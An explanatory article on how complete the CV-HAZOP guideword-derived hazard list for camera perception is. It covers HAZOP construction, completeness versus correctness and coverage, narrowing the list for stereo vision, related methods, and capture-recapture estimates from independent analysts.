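# How complete are guideword-derived hazard lists for camera perception?

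## What is a guideword hazard list for cameras, and what would make it complete?

Camera-based perception systems are programs that extract information from images, such as where the road runs, how far away the next car is, or whether a shape at the kerb is a person. Cars, factory robots and drones depend on them. Such a system can fail even when every part works as designed. For example, low sun can wash out the picture, a glass door can be almost invisible in it, or the program can mistake a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a van for a pedestrian. A visual hazard is a situation or relation of this kind, in the scene, the camera or the processing, that can degrade a vision algorithm's output.

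Anyone testing a perception system has to decide which visual hazards to include. Some engineers do this with hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which experts work through a fixed set of prompts, called guidewords, and write down what could go wrong. The best-known result is CV-HAZOP (CV stands for computer vision), a public list of visual hazards that researchers at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna and their partners published in 2015. Its value for testing depends on how complete it is, and "complete" can mean several things.

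### How a HAZOP works

A HAZOP team of experts first models the system and divides it into parts, called locations. For each location, the team names the properties that describe it, called parameters. It then applies guidewords, short prompts such as "No", "More" or "Other than", to every parameter. One guideword applied to one parameter at one location is called a combination. For each combination, the team asks what the words could mean there, what would follow, and whether the result would be dangerous.

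A pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor has flow as one of its parameters. The guideword "no" applied to flow means the pipe has no water, perhaps because a valve is shut or a pump has stopped, and the reactor overheats. "Reverse" means the water runs backwards, which has different causes. The team then does the same for temperature and pressure before moving to the next part of the plant. A guideword carries almost no information of its own, but it prompts experts to consider deviations they might otherwise overlook.

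Two other standard methods are failure modes and effects analysis, which starts with the components and the ways each can break, and fault tree analysis, which starts with an accident and works back to its causes. For example, a car hits the car in front if it is going too fast and doesn't brake enough. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues chose HAZOP over both because it suits systems that analysts know little about at the outset, and because they saw its guidewords as a source of inspiration that the other methods lack.

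### From pipes to pictures

The AIT team modeled a vision system as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, travels through a medium such as air, strikes one or more objects, and reaches the camera, which turns it into digital data for an algorithm to process. Information can be lost or distorted at every step. A hazard in this model is any circumstance or relation that causes such a loss. The team filed each hazard under the location where the loss first occurs, even if the damage shows only in the algorithm's output.

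In a short article for the magazine ERCIM News, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger describe five locations: light sources, medium, objects, observer (the camera) and algorithm. The full analysis has seven, because it splits the camera into optomechanics and electronics and separates single objects from the relations between objects, such as one hiding another. Each location has its own parameters. The medium has five: transparency, spectrum (its colour), texture (such as waves on a water surface), wave properties such as polarisation, and the particles in it.

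Seven of the guidewords are standard in every HAZOP: "No", "More", "Less", "As well as", "Part of", "Reverse" and "Other than". The team added ten for deviations in space and time. "Where else" covers light that reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction, and "Temporal periodic" covers a lamp that flickers at 50 hertz. Opposites such as "Faster / Slower" count as one guideword.

The 52 parameters and 17 guidewords give 884 combinations. Nine experts spent a year on them and produced a list of 947 entries, one per line. There are more entries than combinations because one combination can have several meanings, each with several consequences. Other combinations produced no entries. For example, "Close" and "Remote" do not apply to a camera's electronics.

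Zendel's doctoral thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), gives a later, higher count of 1,470 entries for the online version of the list. The 523 additional entries may not all be newly found hazards. In *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, a copy that other researchers annotated for their own work, the rows run from 0 to 1469, but some have only the word "MISSING" in place of a meaning, and many only refer to another row.

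### One entry from start to finish

For example, the experts interpreted the location "Object", the parameter "Texture" and the guideword "No" to mean that the object has no texture. Texture here is the variation in brightness and colour across a surface. The consequence is that the object appears uniform, and the resulting hazard is that no reliable correspondences can be found.

Stereo vision is an example of that last step. Two cameras side by side photograph the same scene. A program looks for the same point in both images and uses the shift between its two positions to compute how far away it is. On a plain white wall, every patch looks like its neighbours, so the program may match the wrong patches and compute a wrong distance, or find no match and compute no distance at all.

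The longer wording in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* is broader. An object without texture may be one colour, highly reflective or transparent, and algorithms that rely on texture will not work on it. A second row for the same combination adds that fewer distinctive points, such as corners and edges, can be detected.

Other guidewords lead from the same parameter to different hazards. "Reverse" gives an object that looks like its own photographic negative. "Spatial periodic" gives a repeating pattern, such as a fence with identical slats, on which a stereo program can match one repeat with the next and compute a false depth. The method is attractive because fewer engineers would think of the fence unaided than would think of the blank wall, which most would.

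### Why a gap in the list matters

Nobody can test a vision system on every possible image. Zendel and colleagues calculate that a small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256 to the power of 307,200 possible versions, or about 10 to the power of 739,811. Software testers usually avoid testing every input by sorting inputs into classes that a program should handle alike and testing one member of each class. These classes are hard to define for images, since no one can define mathematically all the images that show a tree.

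The hazard list replaces those definitions. All images with glare form one class, all images with an untextured object form another, and a test set needs at least one image from each class. Zendel and colleagues wrote that instead of driving a million kilometres to test an algorithm, "we systematically select the right 100 km."

Evaluators first state what the system is for and under which conditions it should work. For road vehicles, these conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD) and include the type of road, the weather and the time of day. Experts then produce a task-specific list by removing entries from the general list that do not apply and rewording those that are too vague. For stereo vision, they kept 289 of the 947 entries. The evaluators then mark which hazards on the task-specific list occur in the test images, and report the share that do as the dataset's coverage.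 A hazard that occurs in no image can serve as an informal specification for a new test image.

If a hazard is missing from the list, nobody checks whether the test images show it or orders new images that do. Coverage can therefore reach 100% while the hazard remains untested. Zendel warns in his thesis that gaps in test data can lead to dangerous situations once a system is in operation. He offers the checklist as a remedy, but it can expose only the gaps that correspond to its entries.

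Early on, the 2015 paper describes creating an "exhaustive checklist" that would "ensure completeness of test datasets" if testers included all the relevant hazards from it. But its conclusion says that the list "is not considered final" and will be updated with lessons from evaluations, tests and systems already in use. In the slides *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*, Murschitz (2018) called the list "a good starting point / framework".

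These statements are consistent if "exhaustive" describes the aim and "not final" describes the current state of the work. However, they fit poorly with using the list as a benchmark. A tester can learn something about real-world hazards from a figure of 70% only if the list is already reasonably close to exhaustive, but the plan to learn from systems in operation makes sense only if the analysis has missed hazards that operation will reveal.

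### Four senses of completeness

A list has *combination completeness* when the team has examined every combination. A team that applies only the guidewords "More" and "Less" to a camera's exposure will consider pictures that are too bright or too dark, but by skipping "Before / After" it will miss a flash that fires after the exposure has ended. This is the easiest sense of completeness to audit, because the combinations form a table and an auditor can look for empty cells.

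*Model completeness* requires that the model contain every relevant cause. Suppose the team had left "Particles" out of the parameters of the medium. The table would lose seventeen combinations, and the team could still fill in every one of the other 867. Someone might still identify fog by combining "Transparency" with "Less". The snowflakes that light up in front of the headlamps at night would be easier to miss, since none of the remaining combinations would involve particles.

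*Meaning completeness* requires that the experts find every meaning of each combination. "As well as", applied to the texture of an object, has three rows in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*. One describes an object with more texture than expected in some places and less in others, and another describes a mixture of regular and irregular patterns. In the remaining row, the texture resembles the silhouette of another object, and object recognition reports something that is not there. The life-size photograph on the van is an example of this. An analyst who had written down only the two rows about patterns would have had no reason to think the combination was unfinished.

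*Practical completeness* holds when the hazards left off the list cause few failures in use. It depends on the ODD as much as on the list. A list that omits snow may be adequate for a warehouse robot but not for a car in the Alps. Some omissions also matter less than others. For example, one row of the checklist covers relativistic effects from a light source that moves faster than expected, and deleting that row would not matter for a road vehicle.

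A list can have combination completeness and still be badly incomplete in the practical sense. Suppose a team examines all 884 combinations but, for "As well as" and texture, records only the two rows about patterns. An auditor finds no empty cell, and the perception system does well on a test set built from the list. The car then goes into service in a city where the buses carry life-size photographs of people, and it brakes for them several times a day. Most of its false alarms come from one missing row out of more than nine hundred. Conversely, a team could skip every combination about the polarisation of light and, for many ordinary cameras, do little harm.

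Someone deciding whether a vehicle may go on the road needs practical completeness. ISO 21448 is a standard for road vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them is broken. It calls a condition in the world that sets off such behaviour a triggering condition. A visual hazard may be one. For example, the white wall that spoils a depth map becomes a triggering condition when the car fails to brake because it doesn't know how far away the wall is. Zendel notes that "hazard" in CV-HAZOP mostly means a loss of sensor data quality, whereas in classical safety analysis it means something that can injure or kill.

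### Completeness, correctness and coverage

Completeness is also easy to confuse with two other properties. Write H for the set of hazards that matter in a given ODD, L for the task-specific list and D for the hazards that occur in a test dataset. Then, if every hazard counts equally:

- completeness = the number of hazards in both L and H, divided by the number in H
- correctness = the number of hazards in both L and H, divided by the number in L
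- coverage = the number of hazards in both D and L, divided by the number in L

A hazard list is correct if the hazards on it are real. Adding every oddity anyone can imagine would make the list more complete but less correct, because it would include harmless entries. Keeping only the entries confirmed by experiment would make it correct but probably very incomplete. The AIT team found that stereo algorithms made more errors in image areas with listed hazards than in the images as a whole. This is evidence that the list is correct, but the experiment could not show what was missing from it.

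Coverage describes the dataset. It is the share of listed hazards that appear there. Zendel and colleagues call this share "a measure of completeness", which makes it easy to confuse with the completeness of the list. Suppose that 100 hazards matter and that the list contains 80 of them and nothing else. The list is 80% complete and 100% correct. If a dataset shows 56 of the listed hazards and none of the 20 missing from the list, its coverage is 70%, but it contains only 56% of the hazards that matter.

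The practical sense also needs weights, because a hazard that a car meets every day and that leads to collisions should count for more than one it meets once in ten years. These weights matter most in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An engineer who cites a hazard list in a safety case is making a claim about H. Anyone with the list and the images can count the entries in L and the hazards in D, but no one can count H this way, because that would require already having the complete list.

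## Does working through every guideword combination rule out gaps?

The argument for CV-HAZOP's completeness begins with the fact that its experts examined all 884 combinations of their 52 parameters and 17 guidewords. An auditor can see every question they asked, which isn't possible with a brainstormed list. A hazard can therefore be missing only if no question pointed to it or if the experts overlooked it when they answered.

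A table with no skipped cells gives only combination completeness. Ruling out gaps also requires meaning completeness, model completeness, and guidewords that prompt for every way a parameter can deviate. Model completeness depends on the choice of locations and parameters.

The locations are the easiest part to defend. A camera registers a scene only through light, so information can be lost only at the source, on the way, in the camera or in the program that processes the image. Zendel and colleagues also drew on established theory for their model, including the rendering equation, which graphics programs use to calculate how much light from a scene reaches a virtual camera. Anyone who wants to add a location has to name a point on this path that the existing seven leave out.

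### How full the table is

For each guideword at each location, Zendel and colleagues published the share of parameters for which the combination had a meaning. An interpretation from one contributor was enough. These are their figures for some of the guidewords:

| Location | No, More, Less | As well as | Reverse | Before | Remote | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | 100% | 100% | 56% | 67% | 38% | 56% |
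| Medium | 100% | 100% | 80% | 20% | 100% | 40% |
| Object | 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% | 73% | 30% |
| Objects (relations) | 100% | 100% | 82% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Camera optomechanics | 100% | 93% | 75% | 64% | 67% | 58% |
| Camera electronics | 100% | 100% | 80% | 83% | 0% | 20% |
| Algorithm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 33% |

The authors explain the low values by saying that some guidewords do not fit some parts of the system. Besides "Close" and "Remote" for the camera's electronics, they say that the concept of space does not apply to a number of parameters elsewhere, and that the guidewords about time suit the medium and the optomechanics badly. These reasons account for most of the lowest figures, but not for "Reverse", which concerns neither space nor time and was meaningful for only 56% of the light source's parameters.

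An empty cell can mean that the words make no sense together, or that nobody thought of a meaning for them. The authors add that even badly fitting combinations led analysts to interpretations that would have been hard to find otherwise. That is a good reason to use the method, but it also makes the remaining empty cells less reassuring, since some of the filled cells must have looked just as senseless at first.

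A full cell proves little either. The team wanted as many meaningful entries as possible, and people who look for a meaning for "Reverse" can usually find one. The share counts a cell as filled even if its entry is vague or a second or third entry is missing.

### Parameters and guidewords that nobody thought of

A forgotten parameter, as in the example without "Particles", leaves no empty cell in the table. In the 2017 journal version of their paper, reprinted in Zendel's thesis, Zendel and his co-authors warn that with too few parameters a location is "insufficiently modeled" and the analysis "will likely contain gaps". They also warn that too many parameters add work and redundancy. The choice of 52 parameters is therefore a compromise between thoroughness and time. At the original pace of 884 combinations in a year, one more parameter would have taken about a week and one more guideword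 about three weeks.

That is little enough work that time alone would hardly have kept an important parameter out, but somebody has to think of the parameter first. The authors write that a location's parameters should be "adequate for its characterization", but they give no procedure for checking this. An analyst who has never worked with polarised light could leave out "Wave properties" and still think the medium was adequately described.

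The seven standard guidewords formally cover every deviation, because a quantity can be absent, too high, too low or right, and "Other than" takes in any complete substitution. But a prompt that broad doesn't suggest any particular hazard. "Other than" could in principle lead someone to think of a lamp that flickers at 50 hertz, but "Temporal periodic", one of the ten guidewords the AIT team added, is much more likely to do so.

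Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, analysed a driverless truck that follows road workers along the hard shoulder of a German motorway and shields them from traffic. They found no guidewords in the HAZOP standard for the tasks of an automated vehicle, so they also wrote their own, such as "physically not possible" for a planned movement. Like the AIT team, they judged that the standard set gave too few prompts for their subject. Nobody has shown that the AIT team's seventeen guidewords give enough prompts for cameras.

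### When the last meaning has turned up

The contributors had to assign at least one meaning to a combination, but the procedure has no rule for when an analyst may stop looking for more.

A single property, such as mirror-like reflection, could mislead a stereo program in several different ways. In 2017 Zendel and several co-authors drew up a shorter checklist for stereo vision, which Zendel also reprints. It has separate entries for an irregular, mirror-like reflection across a large part of the image, a concave mirror that shows part of the scene upside down, a clear reflection of the camera itself, and the endless copies seen by a camera between two parallel mirrors.

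The 947 entries average 1.07 per combination, but this does not show whether the analysts stopped too soon. One would expect an average this low if most combinations have one sensible meaning, but also if tired analysts wrote down the first thing that occurred to them and moved on.

### Two hazards at once

The guideword method considers deviations one at a time, but real scenes combine them. Suppose a lane-keeping program works in low sun on a dry road and on a wet road under cloud. When low sun strikes a wet road, the glare hides the lane markings and the program loses the lane. A tester with one image of low sun and one of a wet road would mark both hazards as covered and miss this failure.

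The 884 combinations make 884 × 883 / 2 = 390,286 pairs. At the pace of the original analysis, the team would need more than 440 years to discuss them all. There are about 115 million sets of three.

Most pairs of hazards would not be worth discussing, because the two cannot occur together or do no more harm together than each does alone. The list also contains some pairs. One of its locations covers relations between objects, and the guideword "As well as" prompts an analyst to think of two things at once. The 2017 stereo checklist pairs some lens faults with the scenes that make them visible. For example, it pairs chromatic aberration, which leaves coloured fringes around objects, with an image full of visible edges. The experts arrived at such pairs by insight. Nobody worked through the pairs in order, so the argument from construction does not apply to them.

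The way testers choose images makes the omission worse. Testers in the 2017 analysis were told to prefer images that show a single hazard with no overlap. This makes it easier to learn which hazard caused an error, but it leaves fewer scenes with two hazards in the test set. WildDash, a set of driving images that AIT researchers built with the help of the list, partly remedies this. They recorded how severely each of ten groups of hazards affects every image, so a tester could pick out the images with two. But their own measure of a hazard's impact still covers one group at a time.

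Bagschik and colleagues excluded combined failures. For each of the truck's four operating modes, their database generated 5,328 events, each combining a malfunction with a scene. They kept only events with one malfunction or one breach of the system's limits, in line with ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. In the truck's main mode, this removed 1,296 of the 5,328 events. They say the number of relevant events would rise significantly if they considered two or more malfunctions.

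Fault trees, which the AIT team decided against, suit combinations better because a branch can require two causes at once, such as excessive speed and weak braking. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use an extended HAZOP together with fault trees to break down a whole system's safety requirements into requirements for its learned parts. They call this the most practical solution for now and expect no definitive one while the technology is changing so fast. A fault tree can only combine causes that someone has put into it, so it helps with the pairs but doesn't solve the problem of the missing parameter.

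### Failures inside a learned network

Many perception systems now contain a learned network, a program trained on example images instead of following hand-written rules. CV-HAZOP treats everything after the camera as one location, "Algorithm", and keeps it generic so that it fits any vision program. In the published figures, "Algorithm" is the only location where every standard guideword had a meaning for all of the parameters, and every temporal guideword did there too.

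Entry 1350 results from applying "Part of" to the algorithm's models and reads "Models are incomplete". Its consequence is that the system uses incomplete model data, and its example is "Misdetections due to incomplete models". No one could photograph a test image for this entry, whereas they could for entry 271, which concerns particles in the air that move faster than expected, blur in the picture and obscure the scene. A photographer could capture that in driving sleet.

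Nearly any mistake by a learned network would fit entry 1350. A network that overlooks people in wheelchairs because its training images contained too few of them has an incomplete model. One could argue that a network that brakes for a photograph on the side of a van does too. If the entry covers both, the list is complete for learned networks by definition, and a tester learns nothing from that. The entry seems to describe a broad class of hazards without identifying any particular one.

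The model also leaves out training. Its route begins with the light in the scene the camera is filming, so it doesn't include the images the network learned from or the people who labelled them. A mistake in the images or labels can cause a failure years later.

Later HAZOP variants for learned systems show that examining a single location can miss hazards. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) call the existing guidewords unproven for machine learning and expect they might miss some deviations. Their method, HILLS, examines a system at three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the network, and the network's layers. They tried it on an underwater robot that looks for a dock with a camera and a learned object detector.

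At the development level, they examined steps such as collecting, labelling and cleaning the data, and asked what could go wrong at each. The problems they found included workers attaching wrong labels, attackers contaminating the training data, and cleaning that stops halfway. Inside the network, they found badly chosen settings in a pooling layer, which condenses the image and can discard information the detector needs. CV-HAZOP's "Algorithm" location could have included any of these under some heading, but nothing in it prompts an analyst to examine how the data are labelled.

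Qi and colleagues added five guidewords: "Wrong", "Invalid", "Incomplete", "Perturbed" and "Incapable". Some of them repeat old ones, since "Incomplete" is close to "Part of". "Perturbed" adds the possibility that someone alters the data on purpose, which none of CV-HAZOP's seventeen guidewords prompts the analyst to consider. The results are still of limited use for choosing test images, because many of the rows end in "low prediction accuracy" or "wrong outputs". A developer can use these entries to decide where to look for a cause, but they don't describe what the failing image would show.

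HILLS has no better claim to completeness than CV-HAZOP. Qi and colleagues want it to cover all potential hazards, but they let analysts skip the innermost level once the analysts have found and dealt with all the hazards at the other levels. To apply that rule, an analyst would already need to know that no hazards remain. Qi and colleagues also describe the choice of guidewords as quite subjective, because different experts may use different words for the same cause.

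### From 947 entries to 289

Even a complete general list would not guarantee that a tester's task-specific list is complete, because testers make that list mostly by deleting entries. For stereo vision, six experts, some of them new to the general list, reviewed its 947 entries. They judged 552 not applicable and 106 undeterminable, and kept the remaining 289 (31%).

Many of the deletions follow from the way Zendel and colleagues defined the task. They assumed greyscale images, two perfectly synchronised cameras and a program that doesn't use earlier frames, which removed colour hazards and many timing hazards. They did this to reduce the work in a demonstration, and they say that the assumptions should be revised for a specific evaluation. The cameras on a real car can lose synchrony, so an engineer who reused the 289 entries unchanged would miss hazards that were harmless to omit in the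 demonstration.

To save time, the authors suggest using earlier evaluations of comparable tasks as templates, so a mistaken deletion would pass from one project to the next. They describe no second review of the 552 rejected entries. If one rejection in twenty was a mistake, the stereo list lost about 28 hazards, almost a tenth as many as it kept. A second person could have roughly estimated the actual error rate by checking a random hundred of the rejected entries, which would have taken perhaps a day.

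The experts set aside the 106 undeterminable entries because nobody could tell from the images alone whether the hazard was present. A photograph cannot show, for instance, how a program rounds its numbers. Some of these hazards may well matter for stereo vision, since a hazard can be dangerous even if images don't show it.

The undeterminable entries can also change the coverage figures a good deal. KITTI, a widely used set of road scenes, showed 76 of the 289 hazards, a coverage of 26%. If all 106 undeterminable entries belonged on the list, it would have 395 hazards, and KITTI's coverage would be between 19% and 46%, depending on how many of the 106 are present in its images but impossible to see.

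The 2017 stereo checklist came from a second round of narrowing. Zendel and his co-authors had noticed that analysts read the same generic entry in considerably different ways, so this time they wrote one agreed description for each hazard. They began with about 750 entries, cut them to 350 by removing what was clearly outside stereo vision, and ended with 117. Both rounds covered indoor rooms and road scenes. The list shrank from 289 entries to 117 partly because the team merged many duplicates. But they also removed some entries as too extreme for the task, and a tester is unlikely to think of rare, extreme situations again without the list.

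WildDash went furthest, rewording the entries for semantic segmentation (assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or person) and then sorting them into ten groups, including blur, overexposure, particles and windscreen. The grouping was a compromise, because real footage had too few examples to evaluate each hazard separately and an image often does not show whether motion or poor focus made it blurry. As a result, mist, fog, rain and snow all count as particles, so a dataset with plenty of daytime fog can do well in that group without a single image of snowflakes lit by headlights at night.

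### Other ways to build a list systematically

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association starts from physics in its framework for evaluating automated driving, and the ISO 34502 standard follows a similar approach. The reasoning is that a car can meet endlessly many situations, but its sensors work on a small number of physical principles, so an engineer can finish checking how each principle can fail.

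This resembles the AIT team's argument that all information arrives as light, and it has the same strength, since physics limits how a picture can go wrong on its way to the program. But physics does not limit how the program can misread a good picture. The photograph on the side of the van reaches the camera sharp, well lit and undistorted, so a derivation from optics alone would reveal no fault in it.

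PerCollECT is an open collection of trees for perception sensors. Each tree works backwards from an effect in the sensor's data to its possible causes, so a reader can follow each branch and ask what else could produce the same effect. Its makers sensibly invite other experts to add branches, acknowledging that some are missing.

The most thorough enumeration is probably the one for the driverless truck. Bagschik and colleagues used a database to combine 37 malfunctions with every scene their categories allowed, so no analyst could skip a case out of fatigue. To keep the number of combinations manageable, they made the categories very coarse. Weather, for example, is either valid or invalid, so the database does not distinguish between fog, hail and low sun. The truck's job is also about as simple as an automated vehicle's can be, and it never drives faster than 10 km/h in its automated modes.

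Even so, they wrote that they could not prove completeness, partly because development was still under way and partly because they knew of no way to measure it. They next planned to compare the database's hazards with those a team of experts had identified.

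## What does agreement between independent analysts show?

Bagschik and colleagues planned to compare their database with a list that experts had drawn up separately. Such a comparison is another way to judge completeness, because the more the lists of two independent analysts overlap, the fewer hazards both analysts have probably missed.

The AIT team could have made this argument for CV-HAZOP, because several people analysed the same combinations. Its strength would depend on how independently they worked and whether some hazards are much easier to find than others.

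### How the CV-HAZOP contributors worked

Zendel and colleagues had several contributors go through the combinations in parallel. At least three of the four authors covered every location. The contributors then compared and discussed their results and merged them into one list. Zendel writes in his thesis that the discussion served to make the entries consistent and remove duplicates.

In the 2015 paper, Zendel and colleagues also thank six other people for extensive contributions: three from Siemens in Munich, and one each from Heidelberg University, the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and AIT itself. With the four authors, that makes ten people, although they count nine experts in their ERCIM News article. They don't say which locations the six helpers worked on, so a reader can rely only on the redundancy of three colleagues from one institute.

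One contributor's interpretation was enough to get an entry onto the merged list. This rule helps completeness, but it means that an entry's presence on the list doesn't show how many people thought of that hazard, and the entries printed in the papers don't give the number. Neither the 2015 paper nor the 2017 journal version reports in its main text how far the contributors' lists overlapped.

This is unfortunate, because the overlap would help show how complete the list is, which its length can't. If the three authors who covered the medium had each listed nearly the same entries, a fourth person would probably have added few, whereas if their entries had mostly differed, a fourth would probably have added many. The merged list could look the same in both cases.

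The redundancy also seems to have been limited to the general list. When the team searched three stereo datasets for the 289 stereo hazards, they divided the hazards evenly among the evaluators, so one person apparently decided whether a dataset showed a given hazard. If that person overlooked it, the dataset's coverage came out too low.

### How separate they could be

The contributors used the same 52-parameter model and the same table of guidewords. The published table gives an example for each guideword, such as two lights shining on the same object for "As well as" and one object partly hiding another for "Part of". The experts were free to go beyond these examples, but if three people list the two lights after reading that example, their agreement doesn't show how well they search.

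The contributors also knew some of the same things. Two of the ten, Humenberger and Zinner, had published a stereo vision program together in 2010, and people who have built a program together tend to know the same weaknesses. The team later tested its hazards on that program and five others. But the contributors came from several employers and included specialists in testing and safety analysis as well as computer vision.

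The contributors held meetings and discussions during the year of work, but the papers don't report whether they met only after everyone had finished a location. If they discussed the light sources before anyone began on the medium, they could have carried a shared interpretation of the guidewords over to the medium.

Sharing ideas probably improved the list, since one expert's remark can lead another to a hazard that neither would have thought of alone. But it also makes the experts' agreement weaker evidence that the list is complete. A team can't easily get the benefits of both open discussion and separate searches unless it keeps everyone's notes from before the discussion.

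### Estimating the hazards that everyone missed

If analysts keep separate notes, their team can estimate how many hazards all of them missed. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) borrows capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of animals in an area. The biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch some more. If half of the second catch have tags, they had probably tagged about half of all the animals.

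For hazards, one analyst's list plays the part of the tagged animals and another's the part of the second catch. Suppose that analyst A finds 60 hazards, analyst B finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. A has then found 30 of B's 50 hazards, or 60%. If B's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, A has found about 60% of them all, so there are about 100. The general formula is:

estimated total = (hazards found by A × hazards found by B) / hazards found by both

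Here, that is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together, the two analysts found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different hazards, so about 20 remain unfound.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. Both analysts must search for the same hazards in a system that doesn't change between their searches. Someone must be able to tell when two differently worded entries describe the same hazard. Above all, B must be no more likely to find a hazard that A has found than one that A has missed.

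Caseley and colleagues point out that the estimate goes wrong if some hazards are easier to find than others. In their example, one analyst finds 30 hazards and another finds 20 of those 30. The formula gives a total of 30, which would mean the first analyst found everything. But the second analyst may have searched carelessly and found only the hazards that almost anybody would find.

This problem can be severe even if both analysts work carefully and never speak to each other. Suppose there are 200 hazards, and each analyst finds 90% of the 100 easy ones and 10% of the 100 hard ones. Each then finds about 100 hazards, and their lists share about 81 easy ones and one hard one. The formula gives 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122 hazards. Together the analysts have found about 118, so only four seem to be missing. In fact about 82 are missing, and 81 of those are hard.

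The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Write *a* for the chance that A finds a particular hazard, and *b* for the chance that B does. If they search separately, then on average:

estimated total ≈ true total × (average of *a* × average of *b*) / average of (*a* × *b*)

In the example, *a* and *b* both average 0.5, so the top of the fraction is 0.25. The average of *a* × *b* is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41. The estimate is 200 × 0.25 / 0.41, again about 122. It is too low whenever the hazards that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. This is very likely for camera hazards, since nearly everyone who works with cameras thinks of glare, but few people think of a flash that fires after the exposure has ended.

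Adding analysts uncovers more hazards, but slowly. Three analysts would together find about 127 of the 200 hazards. That is more than the total of 122 that two of them would have estimated, so a third analyst can reveal that the estimate was too low. But three analysts would still miss about 73 of the hard hazards, and nine would miss about 39.

### Blind spots and specialists

Some hazards may be impossible for any of the analysts to find. For example, a parameter missing from the shared model could hide the same hazards from all of them. Those hazards would be on nobody's list, so they would not affect any of the three numbers in the formula, and the estimate would be the same however many there were.

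The opposite error can occur when the analysts have different specialities. Suppose that half of the 200 hazards concern optics and half concern software. An optics expert finds 90% of the optical hazards and 10% of the software hazards, and a software expert finds the reverse. Each again finds 100, but they share only 18, so the formula gives a total of about 556. That total implies that they have found about a third of the hazards, when together they have found 182 of the 200.

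If the CV-HAZOP contributors agreed on nearly everything, they might have found nearly every hazard, or they might all have known the same things. If they agreed on little, no single contributor's list was complete, but the merged list might still be good. Agreement between a Siemens engineer and a computer vision researcher would be better evidence of completeness than agreement between the two people who wrote a stereo program together.

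### Two contractors and one piece of equipment

Caseley and colleagues tried the method on a real procurement project. The UK Ministry of Defence was paying two competing contractors to develop proposals for the same equipment for a land vehicle, and each had to deliver its own hazard list. The contractors were probably more independent than colleagues at one institute, because competitors have good reason not to share their notes. However, they had the same requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP together with checklists and experience from similar projects. They also spent similar amounts of time, 344 and 350 hours, on three tasks that included the first hazard list.

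An independent safety auditor compared the lists halfway through the phase. At the end, a different auditor, who had not seen the earlier results, compared them again. The halfway lists included hazards of some optional features that the ministry later dropped, so there are two sets of figures for that point:

| Comparison by Caseley and colleagues | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Shared | Found together | Estimated total |
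|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, with optional features | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| Halfway, without them | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End of the phase | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

Some of the unmatched hazards look obvious. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation. Both were safety specialists with experience on other development projects.

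By the end, the contractors had apparently found 46 of about 47 hazards. Caseley and colleagues suggest the improvement may show that the process had matured, but they also stress that matching hazards is subjective. The fall in the estimated total from 67.5 to 46.9 is another reason for caution. Some of the fall may be real, because the designs were still developing. But the number of different hazards found also fell, from 56 to 46, so the contractors must have removed or merged entries, or the second auditor must have matched them more loosely. Both contractors were also working towards the same standard, which could have made their lists more alike without making them more complete.

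The contractors agreed less about how bad the hazards were. They gave 23 of the 35 shared hazards the same severity, but for two others, one contractor chose negligible and the other chose catastrophic. Most of the discrepancies came from differences between the designs. For example, one contractor used more toxic materials. But the practical completeness of a list depends on how much harm the missing hazards do, and two analysts who list the same hazard may rate its severity very differently.

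The comparison was most useful for the specific hazards it identified. Afterwards, the ministry told the successful contractor about some of the hazards the contractor might have omitted, which it could then check one by one without knowing the true total.

Caseley and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by Suokas, who measured what share of the hazards identified in an experiment each person or team had found. With HAZOP, this share reached 100% in only one of three experiments. It was as low as 50% when the count also included events that could lead to an accident and constant conditions that make one likely. In one case, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards, so experience alone does not guarantee a complete list.

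### Two teams in one clinic

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which two groups analysed a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups worked on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks.

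One group used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a form of brainstorming in which facilitators ask questions such as what would happen if a clinic didn't obtain its list of patients. It listed 61 risks in two hours. The other group used a version of failure mode and effects analysis adapted to health care and listed 72 risks in six hours.

Only 17 of the 61 risks on one list and 16 of the 72 on the other had a full match. The counts differ because one risk on one list sometimes corresponded to two on the other. None of the 12 risks that the failure analysis group placed in its most serious category and wanted to analyse further had a full match on the brainstorming group's list. Seven had no match at all, including staff writing down the wrong dose.

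The two groups used different methods for different lengths of time, so the experiment can't show how much two groups would differ if they used the same method. Nine of the ten participants wanted more time. The CV-HAZOP contributors had a year, so they probably overlapped more than these groups did. However, the shared facilitators could have carried ideas from the first session to the second, which would have made the lists more alike.

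Matching the risks was also hard. Two researchers first decided separately which risks matched. Their kappa was 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then added a category for partial matches and settled their disagreements by discussion. They counted each partial match as half a match and used a variant of the capture-recapture formula to estimate that there were 190 risks in total, of which the two groups had found about 110.

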